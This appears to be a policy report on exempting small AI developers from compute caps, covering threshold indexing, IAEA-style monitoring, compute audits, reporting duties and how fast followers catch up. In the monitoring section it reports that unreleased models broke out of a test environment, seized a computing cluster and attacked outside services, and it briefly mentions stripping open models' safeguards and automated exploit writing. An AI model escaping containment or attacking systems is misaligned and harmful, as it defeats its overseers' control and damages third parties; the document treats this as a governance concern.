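Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve will consider raising the fixed-dollar thresholds in its bank rules to account for inflation and economic growth, and then adjusting them automatically every five years. This makes sense for a revenue or asset limit, because inflation otherwise pushes companies over the limit when they haven't grown in real terms, but AI developers can change a great deal in five years.

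A compute threshold is harder to adjust, because faster chips are a reason to raise it while better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Appenzeller, in the a16z conversation, calls any fixed number "a time bomb", since faster chips will eventually let hobbyists exceed it. By his figures, one H100 would need about 800 years to perform 10^26 operations today. If chips became 1,000 times faster over the next decade, as he says they did over the last one, a single chip could do it in under ten months.

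The two trends soon lead to very different thresholds. On the estimates cited earlier, keeping the threshold at the same cost after three years would mean raising it from 10^26 to about 2.8 × 10^26, while keeping it at the same capability would mean lowering it to about 6 × 10^24, roughly 45 times less than the cost-based figure. A law that tells officials only to keep the threshold up to date leaves them to choose between cost and capability, and developers near the threshold will lobby for the higher number.

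Capability seems a better target for a cap, with a separate revenue or spending condition to protect small developers from paperwork. Legislators could also let the exemption expire after each review unless they voted to renew it. Developers who wanted to keep it would then have to persuade the legislature to act, whereas under present state laws anyone who wants to end it has to do so.

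## How exempt actors are monitored

An exemption depends on a condition, such as training compute below a set amount, and someone has to be able to check that the condition still holds. But exempt actors usually file fewer reports and face fewer inspections, which removes much of the evidence for that check. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, had this problem with an exemption it introduced in 1974.

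### The small quantities protocol

Countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons have to let the IAEA monitor their nuclear activities. Many have almost nothing to monitor, so the agency offered them a "small quantities protocol" that suspended most of the detailed procedures. According to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Board Closes Safeguards Loophole*, a country qualified if it had no more than 1 kilogram of plutonium, stayed within higher limits for uranium, and kept no nuclear material in a facility such as a reactor. It didn't have to report how much nuclear material it had. If it built a reactor, it only had to give six months' notice before putting nuclear material into it.

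IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (2005) explains a flaw in the agency's small quantities protocol. The protocol suspended reports and access that inspectors would have used to verify a country's claim that it qualified, both at the start and later on, so the agency had to take each country's word for it. By June 2005, its Board of Governors had approved the protocol for 90 countries.

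Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, preferred abolishing the protocol to repairing it. In October 2005 GAO, the US Congress's audit office, recommended that American diplomats work with the agency to consider eliminating such agreements or reducing their number. By then the IAEA's Board had decided to keep the protocol and rewrite it.

The new text, in IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006), restored the minimum the agency needed. A country must report all its nuclear material at the start and can then combine its reports into one a year. The agency may also send inspectors. A country that has or plans a nuclear facility no longer qualifies for the exemption, and it must notify the agency as soon as it decides to build one. Regular accounting reports and routine inspections remain suspended, so a country with a few grams of material in a hospital still has very little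 to do.

These terms don't seem to have deterred countries. The IAEA counted 76 protocols in force in 2005. In June 2025, 99 countries had one, 86 of them with the new text (IAEA, *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards*, 2025).

The other 13 countries still had the old protocol, because the Board couldn't change an existing protocol without the country's agreement. The number was 11 by the end of 2025, according to Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report. The IAEA has stopped drawing any conclusion about whether these countries use their nuclear material peacefully because it can't tell, but it isn't accusing them of misuse. In June 2026 the European Union was still urging them to update or give up their protocols, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* from its diplomatic service, the EEAS.

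Saudi Arabia still had the old protocol when its first reactor, a small research reactor in Riyadh, was almost finished. After years of talks with the IAEA, it announced in September 2023 that it would give up the protocol, as Al Arabiya's *Saudi Arabia says it plans tougher IAEA checks on its nuclear activities* (2023) reports. Putting nuclear material into the reactor would have ended the exemption anyway. The government formally asked to end the protocol in July 2024, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, and the IAEA confirms that it ended that year. Under the 2005 criteria, the decision to build the reactor would have been enough to disqualify Saudi Arabia from getting a protocol.

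A national legislature could correct an exemption that lacks reporting duties much faster than the parties to a treaty could, because it can change the terms for every exempt AI developer at once. Countries negotiating a treaty on AI should be more careful, since such an exemption could stay in force even after they all agree it was a mistake.

### What a regulator could learn about an exempt developer

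The cheapest way to monitor exempt developers is to have them register their names, owners and chips, and declare the size of their largest training run. Prosecutors could then charge developers that made false declarations. But a registry doesn't show who failed to register, and declarations are unreliable when nobody checks them, as with the French firms that declared 49 employees. Even governments fail to file. In 2005, about 16 countries hadn't sent the IAEA some of the declarations they owed under a separate agreement. A missing declaration usually doesn't mean a country is hiding a reactor, so it justifies little more than further questions.

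Regulators could check a developer's own statement against information from cloud providers and chip sellers. Cloud providers already bill by the chip-hour, so a regulator could use a bill to work out the most computation a customer could have run. At the rated speed used earlier, 10^25 operations take about 2.8 million hours on an H100, so a customer billed for fewer hours can't have trained a model with that much computation on that provider's H100s.

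The ceiling can be far above the compute actually used for training, because the same chips may have been used mostly to answer customers' questions. A developer could also rent from several providers. If it did 6 × 10^25 operations at each of two providers, neither would see a run above 10^26, and the regulator would have to add the two. That requires every provider to identify customers, including their affiliates, in the same way. A chip seller knows who bought a chip but not what the buyer did with it or whether the buyer resold it. IFP, the think tank that published Fist and colleagues' recommendations, wants the US government to keep track of sales of American chips, which would help with at least the first sale.

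Developers file incident reports after something has gone wrong, and they may not notice when it does. In July 2026, according to IFP, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. A laboratory with 12 engineers would probably have fewer people watching for such an incident. In California, it would also have less reason to report what it found, because the law's civil penalty applies only to large developers.

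Whistleblowers can reveal things that reporting forms don't cover, such as a training run that the founders left out of a declaration. Whistleblowers are likely to be less useful at small companies. If only three people knew about the run, the founders could easily guess who reported it, and all three may own shares that would lose their value.

### Auditing compute use

The most thorough method is the audited disclosure that Dean and Larsen propose for leading companies. Each entry in a company's logs would record the chips, hours, user and data involved, and AI systems and people would sort the entries. The published totals would include an estimated error rate.

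The disclosure would also describe a sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classed as something other than capabilities work, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of that compute really went to capabilities research, the sample would have a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of including at least one mislabelled project. If the share were 2%, the chance would be 45%. The auditor would still have to recognise the project as mislabelled from a description written by the company.

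Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version could verify a slowdown, because companies would gain so much from cheating. They argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's compute, a leading company with a million chips could still hide 60,000, while an exempt developer with 1,000 chips could hide 60. Running at their rated speed, 60,000 H100s would complete 10^26 operations in about three weeks.

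Small developers therefore don't need an audit of this kind. A developer with 1,000 H100s can do at most about 3 × 10^25 operations in a year at that speed, however it labels the work. An auditor checking whether it could have passed 10^26 only has to count the chips and, though this is harder, find out whether the developer rented or borrowed any others.

Dean and Larsen recommend publishing the disclosure through a channel where false reporting is punished, starting with the safety framework that California requires. Smaller developers don't have to write a framework, so they would need another channel. A regulator also couldn't rely on automatic reports from the hardware yet. IFP proposes a consortium of government and industry to build prototypes of verification technology, which suggests that the technology will take some time to develop.

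### What binds smaller developers now

As of early December 2026, smaller developers have to do much more in Europe than in the United States. The table covers developers above each law's compute threshold. The duties in New York's law begin on 1 January 2027.

| Method | Smaller frontier developers in California, New York and Illinois | Any developer with a model above 10^25 FLOP in the EU |
|---|---|---|
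| Registration | No; New York requires it only from large developers | Must notify the European Commission |
| Compute reports from cloud providers or chip sellers | No | No |
| Incident reports | Yes | Yes |
| Capability tests | No | Yes |
| Audit of compute use | No | No |

California also forbids all frontier developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, but only large developers have to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. In the EU, developers have to include training compute in their technical documentation, which the Commission can ask to see.

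*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the approach behind California's law: companies are trusted to manage their risks and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The state has very little to verify for a smaller developer. The developer may never have assessed its model's risks, and the state may not learn that the model exists until the developer releases it or reports an accident. This is acceptable for a law that is mostly about transparency at the largest companies, but it would be a poor basis for a cap, because the state couldn't confirm that an exempt developer had stayed within the terms of its exemption.

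### Capability thresholds are harder to police

Several of the methods above are much less useful for capability thresholds than for compute thresholds. A developer can calculate how much compute a training run will use before it begins, but nobody can measure a model's dangerous capabilities until the model exists and someone tests it. A developer therefore can't know in advance when it will cross a capability threshold, so it can't give notice beforehand. Its declaration that it hasn't crossed the threshold is only a guess if it hasn't run the tests.

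Relying on developers' declarations could discourage testing. A developer that tests whether its model can help with a biological weapon might find that it no longer qualifies for the exemption, but if it never tests, it can truthfully say that it knows of no such ability. The duty to test therefore has to apply before anyone knows whether the developer is exempt.

A test result also goes out of date, unlike a record that a training run used 9 × 10^25 operations. The developer may train the model further, connect it to better tools or find instructions that bring out an ability the testers missed. A regulator would have to record which version of a model passed and decide how much change calls for another test.

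Compute records can help a regulator decide which models to test first, but they miss small developers that build on someone else's powerful open model. To find them, the regulator could ask developers which model they started from and whether they added specialised data, such as virology research. The regulator couldn't test every adapted model, because there are thousands and most do harmless things such as answering questions about insurance.

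Screening exempt models with a cheap test first would reduce the cost of evaluating them. Suppose one of 50 exempt models is dangerous. A full evaluation costs $500,000, while a quick automated test costs $10,000, catches a dangerous model 90% of the time and wrongly flags a harmless one 10% of the time. (These numbers are assumptions.) Fully evaluating every model would cost $25 million. Running the quick test on all 50 and fully evaluating only the six or so it flags would cost about $3.4 million, with a 10% chance of missing the dangerous model.

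In an earlier example, applying the rules to the one dangerous model prevented $40 million of expected harm a year. A 10% chance of missing that model would add $4 million a year in expected harm, much less than the $21.6 million saved by testing in two stages, so two-stage testing is better unless the possible harm is several times larger. The government could afford the testing, which would cost $3.4 million. IFP wants Congress to give at least $84 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that would probably run such tests, and the testing would take about 4% of that.

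### A light reporting regime

For a compute threshold, the revised small quantities protocol is a good model because it requires very little of exempt countries but still allows inspections. An AI version for a threshold of 10^26 operations could cover exempt developers that have done a training run above 10^25, or that own or rent enough chips to reach 10^26 within a year (about 3,200 H100s at their rated speed). Developers below both limits would have no duties.

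- A developer would register once, giving its owners, the location of its chips and the names of its cloud providers, and would update this when it changed.
- Each year it would state its total chip-hours, its largest training run and any outside model it had started from.
- It would give 30 days' notice before a run that it expected to use more than half the threshold, and would tell the regulator immediately if a smaller run grew past that point.

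The regulator would compare the yearly statements with totals from cloud providers and chip sellers, and inspect perhaps a tenth of the developers each year. It should choose mostly those that could reach the threshold soonest. A developer with 3,200 H100s would need a year to perform 10^26 operations, while one with 17,000 would need about ten weeks. The IAEA plans inspections in a similar way, estimating how long each country would need to make enough material for a weapon and checking most intensively where that would take two years or less.

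The rough estimate below covers the work for a developer that makes two large runs a year. The hours are assumptions because no such regime exists.

| Task | Hours in first year | Hours in later years |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | 10 | 2 |
| Yearly compute statement | 40 | 20 |
| Two advance notices | 16 | 16 |
| Legal check and signature | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 76 | 48 |

At $200 an hour, this comes to about $15,000 in the first year and just under $10,000 a year after that. Hosting an inspection might take another 60 hours, or $12,000, about once in ten years. A single run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in chip time at 2024 prices, so the first year's paperwork would add 0.2% to that cost. Even if the paperwork cost five times the estimate, it would add only about 1%.

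The regulator's workload would be modest too. If 200 developers were registered, spending a day and a half on each one's papers and ten working days on each of 20 inspections would take about 500 days a year, which is work for two or three people.

Inspections alone would be a weak deterrent. If one in ten developers were inspected each year, a developer that cheated for three years would have only a 27% chance of being inspected. Comparing developers' statements with their suppliers' records would probably catch more cheating. Cloud providers could also refuse to rent 3,200 H100s to a customer that hadn't registered, which would matter more to most young companies than a fine. None of this would catch a developer that had bought chips secretly or used a data centre in a country that didn't cooperate.

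### Objections

Developers might object that compute records reveal business secrets. The totals contain no code or customer data, but a rival who learned that a start-up had given notice of a large run could guess when its next model would appear. The regulator should therefore keep the notices confidential and ask for ranges where exact figures aren't necessary. Full logs of the sort Dean and Larsen describe are more sensitive, because they include transcripts of conversations unless the company has agreed with the customer not to keep them. Exempt developers wouldn't have to hand over such logs. Cloud providers would still have to tell the government who their largest customers were, which some of those customers would reasonably dislike.

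Cost is a weaker objection, at least at this size. The seven-person start-up that Appenzeller describes would struggle with an impact report, but its cloud bills would contain most of the figures for a compute statement. Vague rules could add legal fees, however. A developer unsure whether an abandoned experiment counted towards its largest run might spend more on a lawyer to answer that question than on the rest of the form. A standard form and published examples would help.

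The objection about regulatory creep is stronger. Once a government has a list of small developers and their chips, it can add duties much more easily. The small quantities protocol is a precedent, since countries that had joined it on generous terms later came under pressure to accept stricter ones. The change was limited, though. The final text suspended two more requirements than ElBaradei's report had suggested, because officials didn't want to seem to be adding duties unintentionally, according to Arms Control Today. Legislators could impose similar restraint by listing the duties in the law and not letting the regulator add to them. IFP similarly demands that any new AI policy avoid setting up a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused.

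The rules could also spread to more developers without anyone deciding that they should. As chip prices fall, smaller companies will be able to afford a run of 10^25 operations, and the paperwork will take a larger share of their budgets. The list might grow from 200 developers to thousands, most of them far behind the frontier. Raising the threshold each year wouldn't be safe, because better algorithms make smaller runs more dangerous. The regulator could instead use the statements it had collected, along with test results, to identify which kinds of small developer had never come close to a dangerous capability, and stop asking them for reports.

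## What an exemption would let through at the AI frontier

An exempt developer can obey every rule and still eventually build a model the cap was meant to prevent, because training a model to a given level of capability takes less compute every year. How soon this happens depends on the size of the exemption and how fast training becomes more efficient.

### The time it takes to catch up

Suppose legislators want to stop anyone from building a model with a particular dangerous capability. Today such a model would take *C* operations of training compute, while exempt developers may use only *E*. If better algorithms and data divide the compute it needs by *g* each year, the model takes *C*/*g*^*t* operations after *t* years. An exempt developer can train it once that figure has fallen to *E*, which happens after

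*t* = ln(*C*/*E*) / ln(*g*)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. If the model needs 10^26 operations and the exemption allows 10^25, *C*/*E* is 10. With *g* at 3, the model needs about 3.3 × 10^25 operations after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two, so an exempt developer could train it after 2.1 years.

| Yearly efficiency gain (*g*) | Years if *C*/*E* = 3 | Years if *C*/*E* = 10 | Years if *C*/*E* = 100 |
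|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 16 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 60 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

Making an exemption stricter adds less delay than one might expect. Lowering the limit from 10^25 to 10^24 operations excludes many start-ups and university groups but only doubles the delay.

An exemption set in dollars would give even less time, because chips also improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the improvement in computing per dollar at about 1.3 times a year. With *g* = 3, that shortens the 2.1 years to 1.7. To keep the wait constant, a government would have to lower an exemption set in compute by two-thirds every year. The paper also concludes that governments will have to monitor a growing amount of compute, or monitor a large amount from the start.

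### Why estimates of efficiency range from 3 to 60

The lowest value in the table comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves every 8.4 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a factor of about 6.3 to 1.8 a year. The study covers only pre-training, so it leaves out what developers have since learned about improving a model afterwards.

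The value of 6 comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho, Denain and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. They combined results for 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score, and assumed that a model's score equals *k* ln(*F*) + *b*, where *F* is its training compute, *k* is how much the score improves with compute, and *b* is how good the algorithms and data are. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year and *k* averaged 0.168, so the yearly gain is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

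*k* is the weak point because Ho and colleagues could estimate it from only three families of models, all made by Meta. One family gives a yearly gain of 4, another gives 20, and the full range is 1 (no progress) to 50.

The two highest values come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It tracks the least compute any model has used to reach each of a series of capability levels, and does not use the equation. If one model reaches a level with 10^25 operations and another reaches it a year later with 10^24, the gain at that level is 10 times a year. The median gain across levels is 16 times a year, and a weighted average is about 60.

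These figures are extremely noisy. The gain is 2× a year at one level and 30,000× at another, because some of the trend lines are fitted to only two or three models. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic suspected that two inefficient models from Meta and xAI were driving the result. Removing them lowered the average from 57× to 44× and left the median at 16×, and the critic withdrew the point. The critic still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune models for well-known tests. But the critic also considered 3× too low for followers and predicted a thirteenfold fall over the next year at one level.

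Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, which are trained on the outputs of a stronger model, because the stronger model's compute isn't counted. MIRI kept them because followers do learn from existing models. For an exemption, MIRI's choice is right if a leading company has already built the dangerous model and followers can use it. If nobody has built it yet, an exempt developer has nothing to copy, and the lower values are more relevant.

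Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published estimates and estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. At 10-fold, an exempt developer with a tenth of the necessary compute would catch up in one year. At 2-fold it would take 3.3 years, and at 50-fold seven months. The research therefore gives legislators little assurance that an exemption would stay safe for two years.

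### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats efficiency as improving equally for everyone, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the gains depend heavily on scale. By a common estimate, a decade of better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of 22,000. For models trained with 10^16 operations, the factor may have been just 20. Most of the gain at larger scales came from replacing an older design with the transformer, which underlies today's language models and makes much better use of extra compute.

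Epoch AI calculates that the same results imply a gain of only 2.2 times a year at 10^23 operations, which would lengthen the wait from 2.1 years to 2.9. It also warns that the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so the figure is extrapolated across five powers of ten. If the effect is real, it protects a cap only against very small developers, so it would help with an exemption at 10^22 operations, as in MIRI's draft treaty, but much less with one at 10^25.

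Progress also comes in jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes long periods of small refinements interrupted by rare design changes. A regulator might see little change for 18 months and then find that one new technique had put a restricted capability within everyone's reach. If AI systems take over more of the research, the jumps could become more frequent.

An exempt developer might not need to match a leader's training compute if it lets its model reason for longer before answering. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that rules built around large pre-training runs lose much of their effect as developers turn to this kind of reasoning. A cap on training compute wouldn't restrict such reasoning, so the table probably overstates the waits for problems that a model can solve by reasoning for an hour.

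A cap might leave much of the research into efficiency possible, because many new ideas take little compute to test. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, added up the compute used in the papers that introduced 36 advances found in two leading open models. A quarter of the advances needed almost none. About half would still have been possible under a cap set at the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or at eight H100s. The experiments behind the original transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations, which a single H100 at its rated speed would finish in about 11 hours.

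These figures exclude failed experiments and the later work of checking that an idea holds up at scale, so the total compute used was higher. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would have been more careful with it. Barnett also finds that the compute behind a typical advance is growing by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that continues, the median will be about 10^24 operations in 2028, and a strict cap would begin to slow research. But a developer allowed 10^25 operations could still run ten experiments of that size.

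### How far behind followers are

The best evidence on actual developers behind the frontier comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Most developers of these models have much less compute than the leading companies, though some, such as Alibaba, are large.

The best open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI found that they have trailed by four months on average since January 2026 on an index that combines many tests. The gap is somewhat larger in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, gives a lag of six to seven months in October 2026 for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested the previous version in the summer and put it four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models.

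*How far behind are open models* compares results on public tests with results on private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and concludes that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. A gap of four months would then be seven or eight. CAISI, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that the GLM model AISI tested was probably the best open-weight model for cyber operations when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

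Eight months is at the short end of the table, but one pair of models suggests that a follower can make up for a large gap in compute sooner. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 150 and a very rough compute estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 operations. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released less than six months later, scores 148 and used about 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about one-eleventh as much. With *g* = 60, the formula would predict a wait of about seven months. The two scores are within each other's margin of error, and this is only one pair, chosen because both models have a compute estimate.

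Kimi K2.5's training compute is also below 10^25 operations, the lowest compute threshold in the laws and bills compared earlier. A cap that exempted training runs below that threshold would have let Moonshot train the model without needing permission.

### How followers keep up

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho asks how companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute stay so close to them. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two of its Chinese competitors, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (which makes the GLM models), combined.

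A follower could invent better algorithms than the leaders, but Ho doubts that this explains much, because leading companies can run more experiments and pay for the best researchers. A follower could also reproduce the leaders' methods from papers, gossip and new recruits. A small academic team came close to rebuilding AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months. But leaders copy followers too, and a follower that learns of a new method still needs perhaps three months to train a model with it.

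Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, helps followers more than leaders. It doesn't take much data. About four billion tokens (pieces of words) are enough to pass on many of the abilities of DeepSeek's R1 model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, so the efficiency of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 may come partly from its competitors' spending. Ho guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but not quite tenfold.

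Distillation works less well the more a developer shrinks the model. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with 32 billion parameters, the smaller model got 62% on a test of advanced science questions, compared with R1's 72%. A version with 1.5 billion parameters got 34%. Distilled models also tend to do worse outside the tests their developers had in mind.

Because followers learn so much from the leaders, a cap on the leaders would slow the followers too. Suppose, for illustration, that *g* is 16 while there is a stronger model to learn from and 3 when there isn't. An exempt developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute would match the leaders' existing models in about ten months. Matching a model that needs ten times as much compute as those would take it about two more years, because the leaders wouldn't have built one to copy.

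Leading companies could slow followers further by keeping their best models private or offering them only to selected customers. This would cost them revenue and conflict with proposals that encourage companies to release a model before using it internally.

A cap could also help followers. Researchers who wanted to work on larger models would have a reason to leave a capped company for an exempt one, and investors might go with them. Capped companies could keep looking for better algorithms, and some of what they found would leak to followers. Barnett's evidence suggests that finding better algorithms doesn't always take much compute. I don't know how far these effects would offset the loss of stronger models to copy, but I expect they would grow the longer the cap lasted.

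### Compute outside the leading companies

Exempt developers would also need chips, and there are plenty outside the largest AI companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world had the equivalent of about 16 million H100s in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI used 10% to 15% of that. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

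That leaves the equivalent of at least eight million H100s. Performing 10^26 operations in ten weeks would take 17,000, or about 0.2% of them. Most of the eight million are used to choose advertisements, run open models or serve cloud customers, but a developer with enough money could rent 17,000. A shortage of chips therefore wouldn't enforce the cap on its own.

The leaders' share is growing. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, and Anthropic's is probably growing faster, while the world's total has been tripling each year. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies that together start with 20% of the total and keep growing at these rates have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. But in those first two and a half years the total would grow almost 16-fold, so the compute left for everyone else would still grow about twelvefold. A cap that reduced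 the leaders' demand for chips could leave even more for others.

### What carries over from fish, flights and carbon

Earlier limits mostly dealt with harm that adds up across sources. A tonne of carbon dioxide from a new factory warms the planet as much as a tonne from an old one, so a reserve for new factories adds no harm if it keeps total emissions fixed. The harm from AI depends much more on what the most dangerous model can do than on the total amount of computing.

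This makes a reserve less protective than it was for emissions. Suppose a country caps training at 10^27 operations a year and sets aside 5% of that, or 5 × 10^25, for newcomers. If a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations to train today and *g* is 3, in less than eight months it will take only 5 × 10^25. A newcomer that obtained the whole reserve could then train the model without exceeding the national cap. An AI reserve would therefore need a limit on each training run as well as on the total.

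Some AI harm does add up. A model that helps criminals write convincing emails does more damage the more they use it. The chance of an accident also grows with the number of developers, as in the earlier example where a fourth company raised the total risk from 40% to about 50%. An exemption that lets in more developers of equally dangerous models raises the risk in the same way, even if all of those developers are small.

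The older regimes had no close equivalent to copying a model. An Icelandic boat that caught extra cod didn't give every other boat the same catch. A developer that releases its model's parameters gives the model to everyone, including people who could never have trained it and companies the cap was holding back. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that such a release removes the cost of training as a barrier. A single exempt developer could therefore undo the cap for everyone by publishing one model or failing to protect it from theft.

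The significance of a fixed amount of compute also changes each year, unlike that of a tonne of cod. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects that 103 to 306 models will have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, compared with about 30 in April 2025, and that 45 to 148 will have passed 10^26, up from two. Models that stay below these thresholds also become more capable.

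Kumar and Manning also consider a moving threshold that covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would catch a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year, which would help a regulator plan its hiring, but it would be a bad way to define an exemption from a cap. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, so the exempt amount would also grow fivefold. If efficiency also tripled each year (*g* = 3), exempt developers could do each year what would have taken 15 times the exempt amount of compute the year before. If the cap stopped the largest runs from growing, the threshold would stop moving, but efficiency gains would still triple what exempt developers could do each year.

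LaGuardia is the closest of the older cases in one respect, because delays there grew disproportionately to the number of extra flights. The airport could recover once the government had withdrawn the slots, but a government can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

The lessons about firms' incentives and monitoring carry over well to AI, because they concern how people respond to rules, not what the rules limit. Companies will still try to stay exempt, or at least look exempt, and a regulator will still need reports to know whether they qualify.

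### Do followers add much risk?

Supporters of exemptions can argue that a developer behind the frontier adds little risk, because the leaders have already built something more capable. A model by Pilz and colleagues partly supports this. They distinguish two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. For example, the cost of training a system to recognise images with 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same spending buys better performance, so the companies that spend most stay ahead even as others reach the leaders' earlier level.

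If both effects operate, leaders reach each dangerous capability first. A government that watches them closely gets some warning before the capability spreads, and defenders can use the leaders' better models to prepare. For example, a company could have a leader's model find and repair weaknesses in its software before a follower's model is good enough to exploit them. The findings from private tests and CAISI support this reading, because they suggest that followers are further behind than the public scores imply. The leaders' growing share of the world's compute also supports it.

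The opposing argument is that an exemption only changes who passes a capability limit first. If the leaders have to stop at the limit and exempt developers don't, the exempt developers will reach it and go past it. The lags of four to seven months, the shorter waits in the table and the amount of compute outside the leading companies all favour this view.

A model can also do damage without being the best available. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Better models existed at the time, but they didn't protect people still waiting for the update. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that users can easily remove an open model's safeguards, and that AISI thinks the shrinking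 gap between open and frontier models leaves defenders less time to prepare.

In cybersecurity, a weaker attacker is often less dangerous when the defender has a stronger model and enough time to use it. But a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen would be dangerous however far ahead the leading developers were, because having a better model doesn't make it easy to vaccinate a city. Pilz and colleagues make a similar distinction and think governments might have to prevent the spread of some capabilities altogether.

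I think the reassuring view is mostly right about reporting duties but mostly wrong about a long cap. Under a reporting duty the leaders keep advancing, so an exempt follower rarely builds anything that a regulator hasn't already seen at a larger company. A cap stops the leaders and removes the performance effect that was supposed to keep them ahead. All the measurements of how far followers lag come from years when the leaders were advancing, so we can't use them to estimate how quickly an exempt developer would pass a leader held back by the cap.

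Whether an exempt developer catches up then depends heavily on how long the cap lasts. With an exemption at a tenth of the compute a restricted model needs, a six-month pause would end before an exempt developer caught up under any of the four efficiency estimates. Over two years, it would catch up under three of them and fall about a month short under the lowest. A government could delay this by lowering the exempt amount each year, but that would take compute away from small developers that had planned to use it and would have good reason to object.
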